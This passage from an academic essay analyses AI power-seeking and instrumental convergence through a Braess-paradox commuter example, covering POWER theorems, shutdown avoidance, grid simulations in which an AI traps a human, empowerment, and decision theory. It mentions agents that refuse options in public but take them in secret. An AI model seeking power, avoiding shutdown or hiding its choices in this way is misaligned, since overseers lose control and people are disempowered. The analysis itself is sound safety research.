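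Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For every agent that maximises expected utility, being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In the road example, a driver who could decide everyone's route could cross the bridge alone each day at a cost of 190. If she could also keep the other drivers at home, her cost would fall to 20. Power on this scale would protect her from the Braess-type loss because she would control the other drivers' choices.

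### Criticisms that don't depend on other agents

Instrumental convergence faces stronger objections than Braess-type losses. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the claim that power, resources and so on would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Bostrom's definition joins the two. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI system whose only goal was to deliver some milk as soon as possible would have no reason to stop and hoard resources on the way. It would still take the bridge, because it gives up nothing by doing so and the milk arrives sooner.

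Gallow also doubts that a larger menu of options is always useful. It takes longer to think through, and it may provoke "resentment and competition" if other people have smaller menus. The 18-driver example assumes that neither problem arises. Where they do arise, they can leave an agent worse off even when it alone gets the larger menu, which a Braess-type loss by itself cannot do.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires were sampled at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When there are three or more acts and desires follow a normal distribution, it leans slightly towards acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also finds a bias towards preserving the agent's present desires and one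 towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

Much of the apparent conflict with Tarsney's result comes from how Gallow and Tarsney describe outcomes. Gallow thinks that real agents can care about how an outcome came about, so he treats a cost of 300 after accepting access to the bridge as a different outcome from a cost of 300 after refusing it. The driver then has two possible outcomes if she refuses and three if she accepts. Neither set contains the other, so Proposition 1 no longer applies. If each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she accepts with a probability of 3/5 instead of 2/3, so the bias towards having more options is smaller but remains. In an online reply, Gallow notes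 that this bias may conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance, since an act that allows more choices later is less predictable, and says that he has no idea which would be stronger in a particular case.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts Gallow's distinction and argues that anyone who claims AI systems will permanently disempower humanity must also show that the systems would pursue power to that extreme. Thorstad notes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent that finds power useful can have other goals that limit what it will do to get it.

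He applies this to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which show at most that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. A separate argument is needed to conclude that they would disempower humanity. He also doubts the method of counting possibilities. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so we could remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland to go to. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being shut down, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

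Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling of rewards. An agent acts on the goals it has, and the number of shuffled versions that would favour something else need not affect what it does. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled preferences that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he makes a related point about design. We want to know what AI systems will do given the choices their designers make, and we can't learn this from a theorem that ignores those choices. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Thorstad would presumably reply that we do know something about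 its goals.

These criticisms are serious for predictions based on random goals, including the probabilities of 2/3 and 3/5 for the driver's choice. They are less serious for the version with different errands, which doesn't rely on counting goals. In that version, the bridge is the best choice for every driver who would benefit from arriving earlier, no matter how many other goals she might have had. This result depends on a substantive assumption about what the drivers want, which is the kind that Gallow and Thorstad ask for.

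Braess-type losses give neither critic further support. Gallow and Thorstad argue that agents may not pursue something that would be useful to them, or may not pursue it very far. The drivers all pursue the bridge, and they lose because they all succeed. If anything, the example makes Thorstad's argument less reassuring. He is right that most agents stop well short of extremes, but so do the drivers. Each takes an advantage of between 30 and 110, and they still reach a result they all regret, although a longer journey is far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity.

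How much the agents care about one another also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. In the network, when seventeen others are on the bridge, a driver who joins them saves 30 but adds 170 to their combined travel cost, so she will stay off if she gives their costs more than 3/17, or about 18 per cent, of the weight she gives her own. But if all eighteen gave the others' costs a weight of 20 per cent, only two would stay off in equilibrium. Those two would each have a travel cost of 380 and the other sixteen 340, so everyone would still be worse off than before the bridge opened.

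## Can every agent gain options and lose power at once?

The bridge gives each of the eighteen drivers a third route and leaves the two old ones open. If power depends on how many options an agent has, all eighteen have gained power. But before the bridge, all of them could make the trip at a cost of 300, and now none of them can, so they also seem less able to get what they want.

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their formal measure, POWER, is roughly the best payoff an agent can expect, averaged over the goals it might have. They designed it for a single agent, and in 2021 Jacob Stavrianos extended it to several agents in a research project that Turner mentored.

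### POWER among several agents

The best payoff an agent can get depends on what the others do. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project, in which your teammates might carry out your every wish, sabotage you, or pursue goals of their own. His definition therefore starts by fixing a strategy for every agent, meaning a rule for what the agent does given each goal it might have. If σ stands for all these strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's except agent *i*'s, then

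POWER(*i*, σ) = average over *t* of [max over *a* of *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here *t* is a goal the agent might have, *a* is an action open to it, and *f*ᵢ is its expected payoff from that action, given that goal and the others' strategies. For each goal, we take the payoff of the best action against the others' strategies. We then average these payoffs, giving more weight to likelier goals.

An agent's own strategy does not affect its POWER, because the formula replaces that strategy with the best available action. POWER measures what an agent could get, which may be more than it does get. Stavrianos points out that in a chess game between two beginners, either player would win easily by using the best strategy, so both have the power to win even though they can't both win.

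Under this definition, if the other agents' strategies stay the same, a new option raises an agent's POWER by the option's unilateral value, averaged over the agent's possible goals. Since unilateral value is never negative, gaining an option cannot lower an agent's POWER unless the others change what they do.

### Three routes and less POWER

When every driver's only goal is a low cost, POWER averages over that one goal, so a driver's POWER is minus the lowest cost she can reach. Her POWER falls from −300 in the old equilibrium to −360 in the new one.

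To see how averaging over possible goals works, suppose each driver has a deadline that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 400. She gets a payoff of 1 if she meets it and 0 if she misses it. If her choice of route doesn't affect whether she meets it, she takes the quickest one. Her POWER is then the probability that she could arrive on time.

| Situation | Routes open to her | Lowest cost | POWER |
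|---|---|---|---|
| Old equilibrium, no bridge | 2 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Bridge open, nobody has crossed yet | 3 | 190 | 1.00 |
| Everyone else has crossed | 3 | 360 | 0.20 |
| Everyone else has crossed, but she has no access | 2 | 390 | 0.05 |

When the bridge opens, all eighteen drivers have a POWER of 1, since each could meet any deadline by crossing alone. But they cannot all cross alone, and once they have all crossed, each driver's POWER is 0.20, less than half of what it was with only two routes.

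Access to the bridge still gives each driver more POWER than she would have without it, 0.20 instead of 0.05, so a driver who tries to get or keep access is seeking power. This does not imply that a group of such drivers will become more powerful, because "power-seeking" describes what each agent is trying to do, given how the others behave.

Even this limited use of the term can be wrong. In the version with fixed-cost roads at 150, access can end up worth nothing to any single driver. An agent that fought to keep access would then be seeking an option without seeking POWER.

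The fall in POWER also depends on which goals the average includes. Suppose each driver might turn out to be a sightseer, who doesn't care about time and gets a payoff of 100 from the view on the bridge and 0 otherwise. The rest still want a short trip, so everyone crosses. If *q* is the probability of being a sightseer, the bridge changes each driver's POWER by 100*q* − 60(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 3/8. A new option can therefore raise everyone's POWER while making everyone who is in a hurry worse off. The threshold also depends on how we compare a sightseer's payoff with a hurried driver's, which the definition doesn't specify.

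### When the total is fixed

Stavrianos's main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same number *c* whatever they do, so one player can gain only what others lose. In such a game, the players' total POWER is at least *c*, and it equals *c* if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Whatever goal a player has, the best action against the others pays at least as much as the player's actual strategy does. If we average over goals, each player's POWER is at least as large as the payoff that player actually expects. Adding up over the players gives

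sum of POWER ≥ sum of expected payoffs = *c*.

The two sides are equal only if no player could do better, which is the definition of an equilibrium. (With several possible goals, each player must be choosing a best response for every goal that has a positive probability.)

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Even wins 1 from Odd, and if they differ, Odd wins 1 from Even, so *c* is 0. Suppose Even always plays heads and Odd always plays tails. Odd wins every time and has a POWER of 1. But Even could win every time by switching to tails, so Even's POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both players choose at random with equal chances, neither can gain by changing, and each has a POWER of 0.

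Turner did not believe the theorem at first, because he expected the total to be *c* whatever the players did. The total can be higher when Even makes a mistake, because both players' POWER then includes the same win, which Even could get by playing better and Odd is already getting.

Stavrianos draws the broader lesson that as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them, power becomes scarcer, and one agent tends to gain it at another's expense. He calls this power-scarcity. The theorem supports it only for agents who have reached an equilibrium. Before they reach one, a better choice by one player can increase total POWER. Suppose Even plays at random and Odd plays heads 60 per cent of the time, so that Even's POWER is 0.2 and Odd's is 0. If Even notices the pattern and always plays heads, Even's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.2. But Even is now predictable, so Odd's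 POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Stavrianos says that the link between better strategies and lower total POWER probably needs more work.

### Power transferred and power destroyed

A Braess-type loss cannot happen in a constant-sum game. Adding an option leaves all the old combinations of actions available, and their payoffs still add up to *c*. If the larger game is also constant-sum, its constant must also be *c*. The players' equilibrium payoffs add up to *c* before and after the change, so they cannot all have fallen.

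A new option in such a game can transfer power from one player to the other. If Even learns to peek at Odd's coin before choosing, Even's POWER at equilibrium rises from 0 to 1 and Odd's falls from 0 to −1.

The theorem does not cover the drivers, because their total payoff is not constant. But the first step of its proof holds in any game. Each player's POWER is at least their expected payoff, and the two are equal at an equilibrium. In the version where all the drivers want a low cost, their total POWER is therefore −5,400 in the old equilibrium and −6,480 in the new one. The drivers lose 1,080 in total, and no one gains it.

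POWER outside an equilibrium is a poor guide to what a group can achieve. When the bridge opens, each of the eighteen drivers has a POWER of −190, for a total of −3,420. But no arrangement of the drivers brings their total cost below 5,360, so the group could never achieve most of this apparent gain.

Many changes both transfer POWER between agents and change the total. If only one driver on the upper route has access to the bridge, she gains 110 in POWER by crossing, of which 90 comes from the drivers on the lower route and 20 adds to the total.

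Stavrianos suggests that games might lie on a spectrum from constant-sum games to games in which all players have identical payoffs. He suspects that when payoffs are identical, the players' total POWER is as high as possible. This requires a further assumption about coordination. Suppose two friends get 2 each if they meet at a good café, 1 each if they meet at a bad one, and nothing if they miss each other. If both expect to meet at the bad café, neither gains by going elsewhere alone. Each has a POWER of 1 in that equilibrium, although 2 was possible. So agents can end up with less power than they could have had even when their goals don't conflict.

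Turner has since added a warning that the post treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. He now considers this a seriously misleading picture of how training shapes an AI system. The theorem still holds for agents that maximise the payoffs in question, but it does not show whether a trained system will be such an agent.

### A human and a faster learner on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022) measured the POWER of two simulated agents in a series of posts that ends with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI. They did not calculate POWER at an equilibrium, because a game can have several equilibria and an agent's POWER may differ between them.

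The agents learn one after the other. The human first learns the best policy for each of many randomly chosen reward functions, while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies and let the AI learn the best response to each. Finally, they calculate the average payoff each agent can expect from every starting position. They use this order because a powerful AI would probably learn so much faster than people that their policies would seem fixed to it.

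In the simplest experiment, two agents move on a three-by-three grid. They can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states. Each joint state gives each agent a reward between 0 and 1. The agents cannot block each other, but one agent's move can change the other's reward.

When the two agents had identical rewards, their POWER was the same in every state. The human's POWER was higher when the AI was in the centre, where it had the most moves. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914). An AI with the same goals could make better use of a good position than the human could.

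When the agents' rewards were independent, the human's POWER was lowest where the AI had the most options. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so states that were good for one agent's prospects tended to be bad for the other's. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In this experiment, the correlation in POWER reached zero only when the correlation between rewards was about 0.2, a figure that depends on how the researchers mixed the identical and independent cases.

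They then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells and kept the rewards independent. The agents could share a cell in some runs but not in others. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on sharing cells made the conflict milder among short-sighted agents, because two agents standing next to each other got in each other's way and both had more POWER further apart. Among far-sighted agents, the ban made the conflict worse. The AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was much lower there.

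The corridor looks like a transfer of power, while short-sighted agents both lose something when they crowd each other. A correlation alone cannot measure how much of each is happening. In a two-player constant-sum game at equilibrium, the players' POWER would have a correlation of −1 across states, as long as it varied at all. Any two drivers, by contrast, both lose POWER when the bridge opens. A correlation of −0.45 suggests that what is good for one agent is often bad for the other, but we can't determine from it whether their combined POWER rises or falls.

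The experiments also let only the AI choose a best response. The human never adapts to the AI, so the result need not be an equilibrium. The human's POWER is therefore the payoff from its old policies, whereas Stavrianos's definition would use the best response now available. A driver who kept to the upper route out of habit after the other seventeen had started crossing the bridge would have a POWER of −390 by the method Harris and Suo use for the human. By Stavrianos's definition it would be −360, because she could cross too. Some of the human's lost POWER on the grid may likewise come from the rule that it cannot adapt.

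Harris and Suo acknowledge that their set-up fits a world in which AI already learns far faster than people, and fits the transition to that world less well. They describe their results as existence proofs, based on a few anecdotal examples selected from hundreds of runs. Real-world rewards are sparser than the evenly spread ones they used. In every reported experiment, the AI acted at random while the human was being trained, and early tests suggested that this choice affected the results fairly strongly. They did not test for a Braess-type loss by giving both agents a new option.

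### Measuring power without goals

Some researchers avoid averaging over goals by measuring empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence the future states it observes. They often measure it in bits. Roughly speaking, an agent with 3 bits can reliably choose between eight distinguishable futures. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that when several agents selfishly maximise their empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the situation. In some cases, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it.

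*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates empowerment at a Nash equilibrium. It treats each agent as a transmitter that sends signals to its own future through its actions, with the other agents' actions as noise. Each agent divides a limited amount of effort in the way that gives it the most empowerment, given what the others are doing. The agents take turns adjusting until none can gain by changing.

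Their formula allows a Braess-type loss in empowerment itself. Suppose two agents can each act on the world in two directions, with a total effort of 100. Each direction has background noise of 1, and half of the effort one agent puts into a direction is added to the other agent's noise in that direction. An agent's empowerment in a direction is ½ log₂(1 + effort/noise), and its total empowerment is the sum over both directions.

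If each agent must put all its effort into a single direction, they will choose different ones, and each will have ½ log₂(101), or 3.33 bits, of empowerment. If both can divide their effort, an agent that does so alone does best by moving 25 units to the other direction, which raises its empowerment to 3.41 bits. The other agent has the same incentive. In the only equilibrium, both split their effort evenly, the noise in each direction is 26, and each agent has log₂(1 + 50/26), or 1.55 bits. Both agents have more options than before, but each can choose between only about three distinguishable futures instead of ten.

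This example does not depend on which goals we average over, so it avoids the problem with the sightseers. It does depend on how much the agents interfere with each other. If less than about 9 per cent of each agent's effort reached the other, the freedom to divide their effort would leave both with more empowerment. *Equilibria of Channel Selection Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channel* (2011) finds a similar Braess-type paradox among radio transmitters that share channels.

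Shah and colleagues used simulations to study a different question: how groups of empowerment-seeking agents behave. Two agents joined by a tendon cooperated when they were about equally strong, but when one was much stronger, it came to dominate. In a flock of 125, selfish agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Although the researchers measure empowerment at an equilibrium, each agent chooses its next movement as if the others were doing nothing. The resulting behaviour is therefore not an equilibrium, and the simulations do not show whether agents that anticipated one another would do better or worse.

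An AI system can also shift power between people without seeking any for itself. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to help one user on small grids shared with a bystander. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The highest figure came from assistants that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

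When Yang and colleagues instead trained assistants to maximise the combined empowerment of both people, the bystander often gained, but the user earned significantly less reward. That trade-off is closer to a transfer than to a Braess-type loss. The researchers state that their study is not an equilibrium analysis, because only the assistant learns and the two people follow fixed rules.

Equilibria can also exist among agents that care about power directly. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adjusts agents' payoffs to account for power. Payoffs then depend on the agents' strategies as well as their actions, so Nash's usual existence proof does not apply. The paper instead constructs a second game in which adversaries sometimes interfere with the other players' actions. Nash's theorem applies to that game, and its equilibria correspond to equilibria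 of the original problem. But the proof shows only that equilibria exist, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving AI systems the objective of increasing human power overall. They measure power across a wide variety of possible human goals and give extra weight to avoiding inequality. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar measure in several steps, from each person's power to a long-term total. The weight on inequality matters when power moves from one person to another, because such a transfer can leave the plain sum unchanged. In a Braess-type loss everyone loses power, so any total that rises with each person's power must fall, with or without that weight.

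To foresee such a loss, however, an AI system with this objective would have to predict how people will respond to one another. If it assumed for each driver that the others would keep to their old routes, it would calculate that opening the bridge lets each driver cut their cost from 300 to 190, and it would open the bridge to empower them.

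## When would a rational agent refuse the option or want it closed to all?

If an AI system opened the bridge to empower the drivers, all eighteen would soon want it closed again. But none would give up her own access while the others kept theirs. The best outcome for any one driver is to keep her access while the others lose theirs.

| Who can use the bridge | Her cost |
|---|---|
| Only she | 190 |
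| Nobody | 300 |
| Everyone | 360 |
| Everyone except her | 390 |

This is the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) labels the corresponding payoffs, from best to worst, "temptation", "reward", "punishment" and "sucker".

When everyone uses the bridge, a driver would pay up to 60 a trip to have it closed to all, but up to 170 a trip to have it to herself. The wish to escape a Braess-type loss can therefore become a reason to seek power over other agents' options. Because exclusive use is worth more to her here than closure, a driver who at first wanted the bridge closed might end up trying to control who can use it.

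The others might even let her have sole use of the bridge. If she comes from the upper route, the eight drivers who remain there pay 300 each and the nine on the lower route pay 310, so all seventeen are better off than when everybody crosses. They would disagree only about who should hold the key. Moving from open access to a single user saves the group 1,100 in total, or about 61 per driver, so a contest for the key that cost them more than this would leave them worse off than open access. Demolishing the bridge would remove the reason for the contest.

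A driver may have good reason to stay off the bridge even if nobody can demolish it. That depends on whether she will meet the same drivers again, whether they react to what she acquires, whether their decisions are linked to hers, and whether they can all make binding commitments.

### When the same drivers meet again

Suppose the eighteen drivers make the trip every day and start from the even split. They all know that if anyone ever crosses, everyone will cross on every later trip. A driver who crosses today saves 110 now and loses 60 on each trip after that. Let *d* be how much she cares about the next trip compared with the present one. All later trips together then count *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*), so staying off is a best response if

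60*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 110, or *d* ≥ 110/170 ≈ 0.65.

We can also read *d* as the chance that there will be another trip. John Nash pointed out this equivalence when he commented on Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher's 1950 experiment, in which two colleagues played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also described the strategy now called GRIM, which punishes a single defection forever, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

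The threat is believable because crossing is a driver's best choice once she expects all the others to cross. But mistakes can also trigger it. If each driver crosses by mistake on one trip in a hundred, the chance that at least one of the eighteen does so on a given trip is about 17 per cent, and the arrangement lasts only about six trips on average. Patient drivers can use a milder threat. If everyone crosses for two trips after a defection and then returns to the even split, a defector loses almost 120 from the punishment, which is enough to deter her when *d* is at least 0.94.

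Any such threat works only if the others notice the defection. If they notice it with probability *q*, the expected punishment shrinks in proportion. With permanent punishment and *d* at 0.9, the later losses add up to 540, so *q* must be at least 110/540, or about 20 per cent. Even that may be hard to achieve when drivers see only their own costs. If a driver from the upper route crosses, the cost to the nine on the lower route rises to 310. It would rise by the same amount if she switched to the lower route, which breaks no agreement. To tell the two apart, they would have to ask the drivers left on the upper route, whose cost would still be 300 if she had crossed but would have fallen to 290 if she had switched.

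Restraint also breaks down when drivers know which trip will be the last. Everyone crosses the bridge on that trip because there is no later one on which to punish them. The drivers can foresee this, so restraint on the second-to-last trip earns them nothing either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day. Goodyear and colleagues point out that in a game with a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium that survives this reasoning has every driver on the bridge in every round. The post *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* adds that the same thing happens when players know only the maximum number of rounds. It also describes the unravelling as a process of evolution, in which a strategy that defects only in the last round displaces one that reciprocates throughout, and is then displaced by one that defects in the last two.

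People don't always reason this way. Flood and Dresher's players did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds, and Nash doubted that human players could reason backwards through such a long game. By contrast, the students in the 18-driver experiment increasingly chose the bridge as their forty rounds went on. The games differ in several ways that might explain this, including the number of people who have to hold back.

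Even when repetition has no known end, it makes restraint the best choice only for a driver who trusts the others to hold back too. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a similar game invented by his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit alone, each in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but a single press leaves everyone who held back with nothing. Holding back is best if the other nineteen do so too. But if they decide independently, it earns more on average only when each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to hold back. Hofstadter feared that small doubts would grow, because a player who notices herself wavering will suspect that the others are wavering too, and clever players might then press sooner than slow ones.

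### When others react to what an agent acquires

In the original network, one driver's access gives the others no reason to change what they do. Now suppose nobody has access yet and each driver needs a pass to get it. Passes are free, and everyone can see who has one. A new pass starts working the next day, so the others have time to get their own before then.

A driver who applies for a pass can no longer expect to cross alone. If the others respond by getting passes too, she ends up at 360 instead of 300. Their response is believable, because once the rest have passes, each driver saves 30 by having one as well. Nobody applying is therefore an equilibrium, even though crossing is still the dominant choice for anyone who has a pass. But if a driver expects everyone else to apply, she should apply too, so everyone applying is also an equilibrium.

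If she is unsure whether the others will follow her, let *r* be the chance that they all do. Her expected cost with a pass is 190 + 170*r*, so she should refuse it if *r* is above 110/170, or about 0.65. The threshold is the same as for repeated trips because she again gains 110 if the others do nothing and loses 60 if they follow.

Tarsney's theorem about larger sets of options does not apply here, since it requires that having the option doesn't change how others behave. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in his work on bargaining and deterrence that a person can gain by visibly giving up an option, because others then act knowing that she can't use it. Bobble benefits from its forgetfulness in the same way.

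Secrecy removes this reason for refusing. A driver who can get a pass unseen, or use it before anyone can respond, saves 110 on her first trip. If she makes the trip only once, that saving is all that matters to her. So an agent might refuse an option in public and take it in private without any change in its goals.

### When the drivers are copies of one another

In the cases so far, a driver has had a reason to hold back only if she could influence what the others do, through a threat or a reaction. Some philosophers think she can have a reason even without that influence, if the others reason exactly as she does.

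Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. He argued that if a symmetrical dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player must reach it, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13 correctly. Each player can therefore ignore the cases in which their choices differ and compare only what happens if all cooperate with what happens if all defect. The players must also know that they are all rational, know that they all know this, and so on.

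Hofstadter tested the idea in 1983 by writing to twenty friends. Each chose "C" or "D" as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if all chose C and $19 if all chose D. Fourteen chose D and six chose C, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to his argument, such as not wanting a magazine to report that they had defected. Sidney Nagel, who defected, said he had lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but could not do so because his choice would not affect anyone else's.

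Nagel's objection is the central idea of causal decision theory, which recommends the act that causes the best results. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares it with two rivals, using an agent and her perfect psychological twin in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

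- Causal decision theory recommends defecting. The twin's choice is fixed as far as the agent is concerned, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever that choice is.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Learning that she had cooperated would tell the agent that her twin had too, so she should cooperate.
- Functional decision theory, the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, asks which output of the agent's decision procedure would have the best results. Her twin is running the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate", both of them cooperate.

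Under both the evidential and functional theories, identical drivers should avoid the outcome in which all of them cross, but the theories can have different implications when drivers merely behave alike. Suppose low air pressure, which nobody notices, makes drivers more inclined to cross, though each reasons in her own way. A driver's crossing is then still evidence that the others are crossing too, so under the evidential theory it can be irrational for her to cross. Under the functional theory she should cross, because the others' choices don't depend on the procedure she is using.

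A causal theorist would reply that identical drivers who stay off the bridge have each missed a chance to save 110. Yudkowsky and Soares report a similar reply to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor fills a box with money only if she expects the agent to leave a second box behind. On that view, the problem rewards irrational people, and their higher winnings don't make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how, so anyone can get the reward by deciding differently. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether we should judge an act by what it causes or judge a way of deciding by how well its users do, which the bridge example doesn't resolve.

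The dispute matters less if someone designs the drivers. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyzes such problems from the view of the principals who choose the agents' policies. If one company writes a single program for all eighteen cars, its choice causes what they all do, so even a causal theorist would tell it to write a program that avoids the jam. But if eighteen companies each program one car, each company faces the same choice as a single driver, and the dispute returns unless their programs are linked in some other way.

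### What identical drivers should do

Identical drivers can't solve the problem just by staying off the bridge. If all eighteen reason the same way and take the upper route, each trip totals 180 + 210 = 390, which is worse than the 360 it would total if they all took the bridge. Identical drivers who have to make the same choice would therefore choose the bridge.

The drivers need a way to choose the same rule but end up on different routes. Each driver could toss a fair coin to choose between the two old routes. On average, 8.5 of the other seventeen drivers would be on her congestible road, so her expected cost would be 10 × 9.5 + 210 = 305. This is 5 more than in the old equilibrium because the drivers can't arrange an exact split.

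Copies can do slightly better by sometimes using the bridge. Suppose that each driver crosses with probability *p* and otherwise tosses the coin. Each of the others is then on a given congestible road with probability (1 + *p*)/2. A driver uses 1 + *p* congestible roads on average, and pays the fixed 210 with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected cost is

10(1 + *p*) + 85(1 + *p*)² + 210(1 − *p*).

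This is lowest, at about 302, when *p* = 3/17 (about 0.18), and rises to 360 at *p* = 1. A few drivers on the bridge reduce the total, so complete restraint is not ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two-player games with the same feature. It calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" only if no random mixture would leave every player better off than universal cooperation.

Hofstadter noticed the need for randomness in a game he called the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars for sending him a telegram, but pays only if exactly one of them sends one. If all the players reason alike and nobody randomises, either all of them send one or none do, and nobody wins. The best common rule is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which produces a winner a little over a third of the time.

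A driver whose coin sends her to the upper route may be tempted to ignore it, because she could expect 190 if she crossed instead. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores an unwelcome result never really decided to follow the coin. For copies, this has practical consequences, because any reasoning that leads one of them to ignore the coin leads them all to ignore it, and they all end up at 360.

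A shared program that can read each driver's number can assign routes without randomizing. It can send odd numbers to one old route and even numbers to the other, for a cost of exactly 300, or do slightly better by having drivers take turns on the bridge.

### When the others are only similar

All this requires the drivers to be alike and to know it. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that the argument for superrationality fails if the agents are not identical, or don't know that they are. Different agents can also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and then they have to negotiate. Drivers, for example, might argue over who gets the first turn on the bridge.

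A partial link can be enough, however. The paper *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated, so that when one cooperates, the other does so with a probability of 0.8. To apply this to the bridge, suppose for simplicity that the other seventeen drivers act as a block and make the same choice as she does with probability *c*. If staying off means an even split, her expected costs are

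- crossing: 360*c* + 190(1 − *c*)
- staying off: 300*c* + 390(1 − *c*)

Staying off costs less than crossing if *c* is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. At 80 per cent, crossing costs 326 and staying off costs 318. At 70 per cent, crossing costs 309 and staying off costs 327. A causal theorist would reject this comparison because it changes the probabilities of what the others do according to her own choice, although she has no influence over them.

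The paper also notes that a functional decision theorist stops cooperating when the other player doesn't share her decision procedure. A driver who follows the theory would therefore cross the bridge among drivers who don't share hers, as a causal decision theorist would.

Sharing source code is a stricter condition than behaving alike. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of the twin dilemma in which you can see that your opponent has your source code, which will produce the same policy for both of you. You can find out what that policy does only by deciding. The example is meant to show how much depends on what we count as a cause. If your decision fixes the policy, it is no longer obvious that the decision affects only one player.

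### Agreements and readable programs

Drivers who are not alike can still escape the loss by making a binding agreement. Its terms matter, because each driver would most like the others to be bound while she stays free. Suppose eight drivers sign an agreement to keep to the old routes, four on each, and the other ten cross. Each congestible road then carries fourteen drivers, so the cost is 350 for each signer and 280 for each outsider. Each signer gains 10 from the agreement, but if one left and the other seven kept to it, her cost would fall by another 60, to 290.

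One solution is an agreement that takes effect only if all eighteen drivers sign it. If a driver refuses to sign, the agreement fails and she ends up at 360. If she signs, she ends up at 300 when the others sign and is no worse off when they don't. Someone has to enforce the agreement afterwards, though, since every signer could still save 110 by crossing.

Computer programs that can read one another might not need an enforcer. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that such equilibria can include mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

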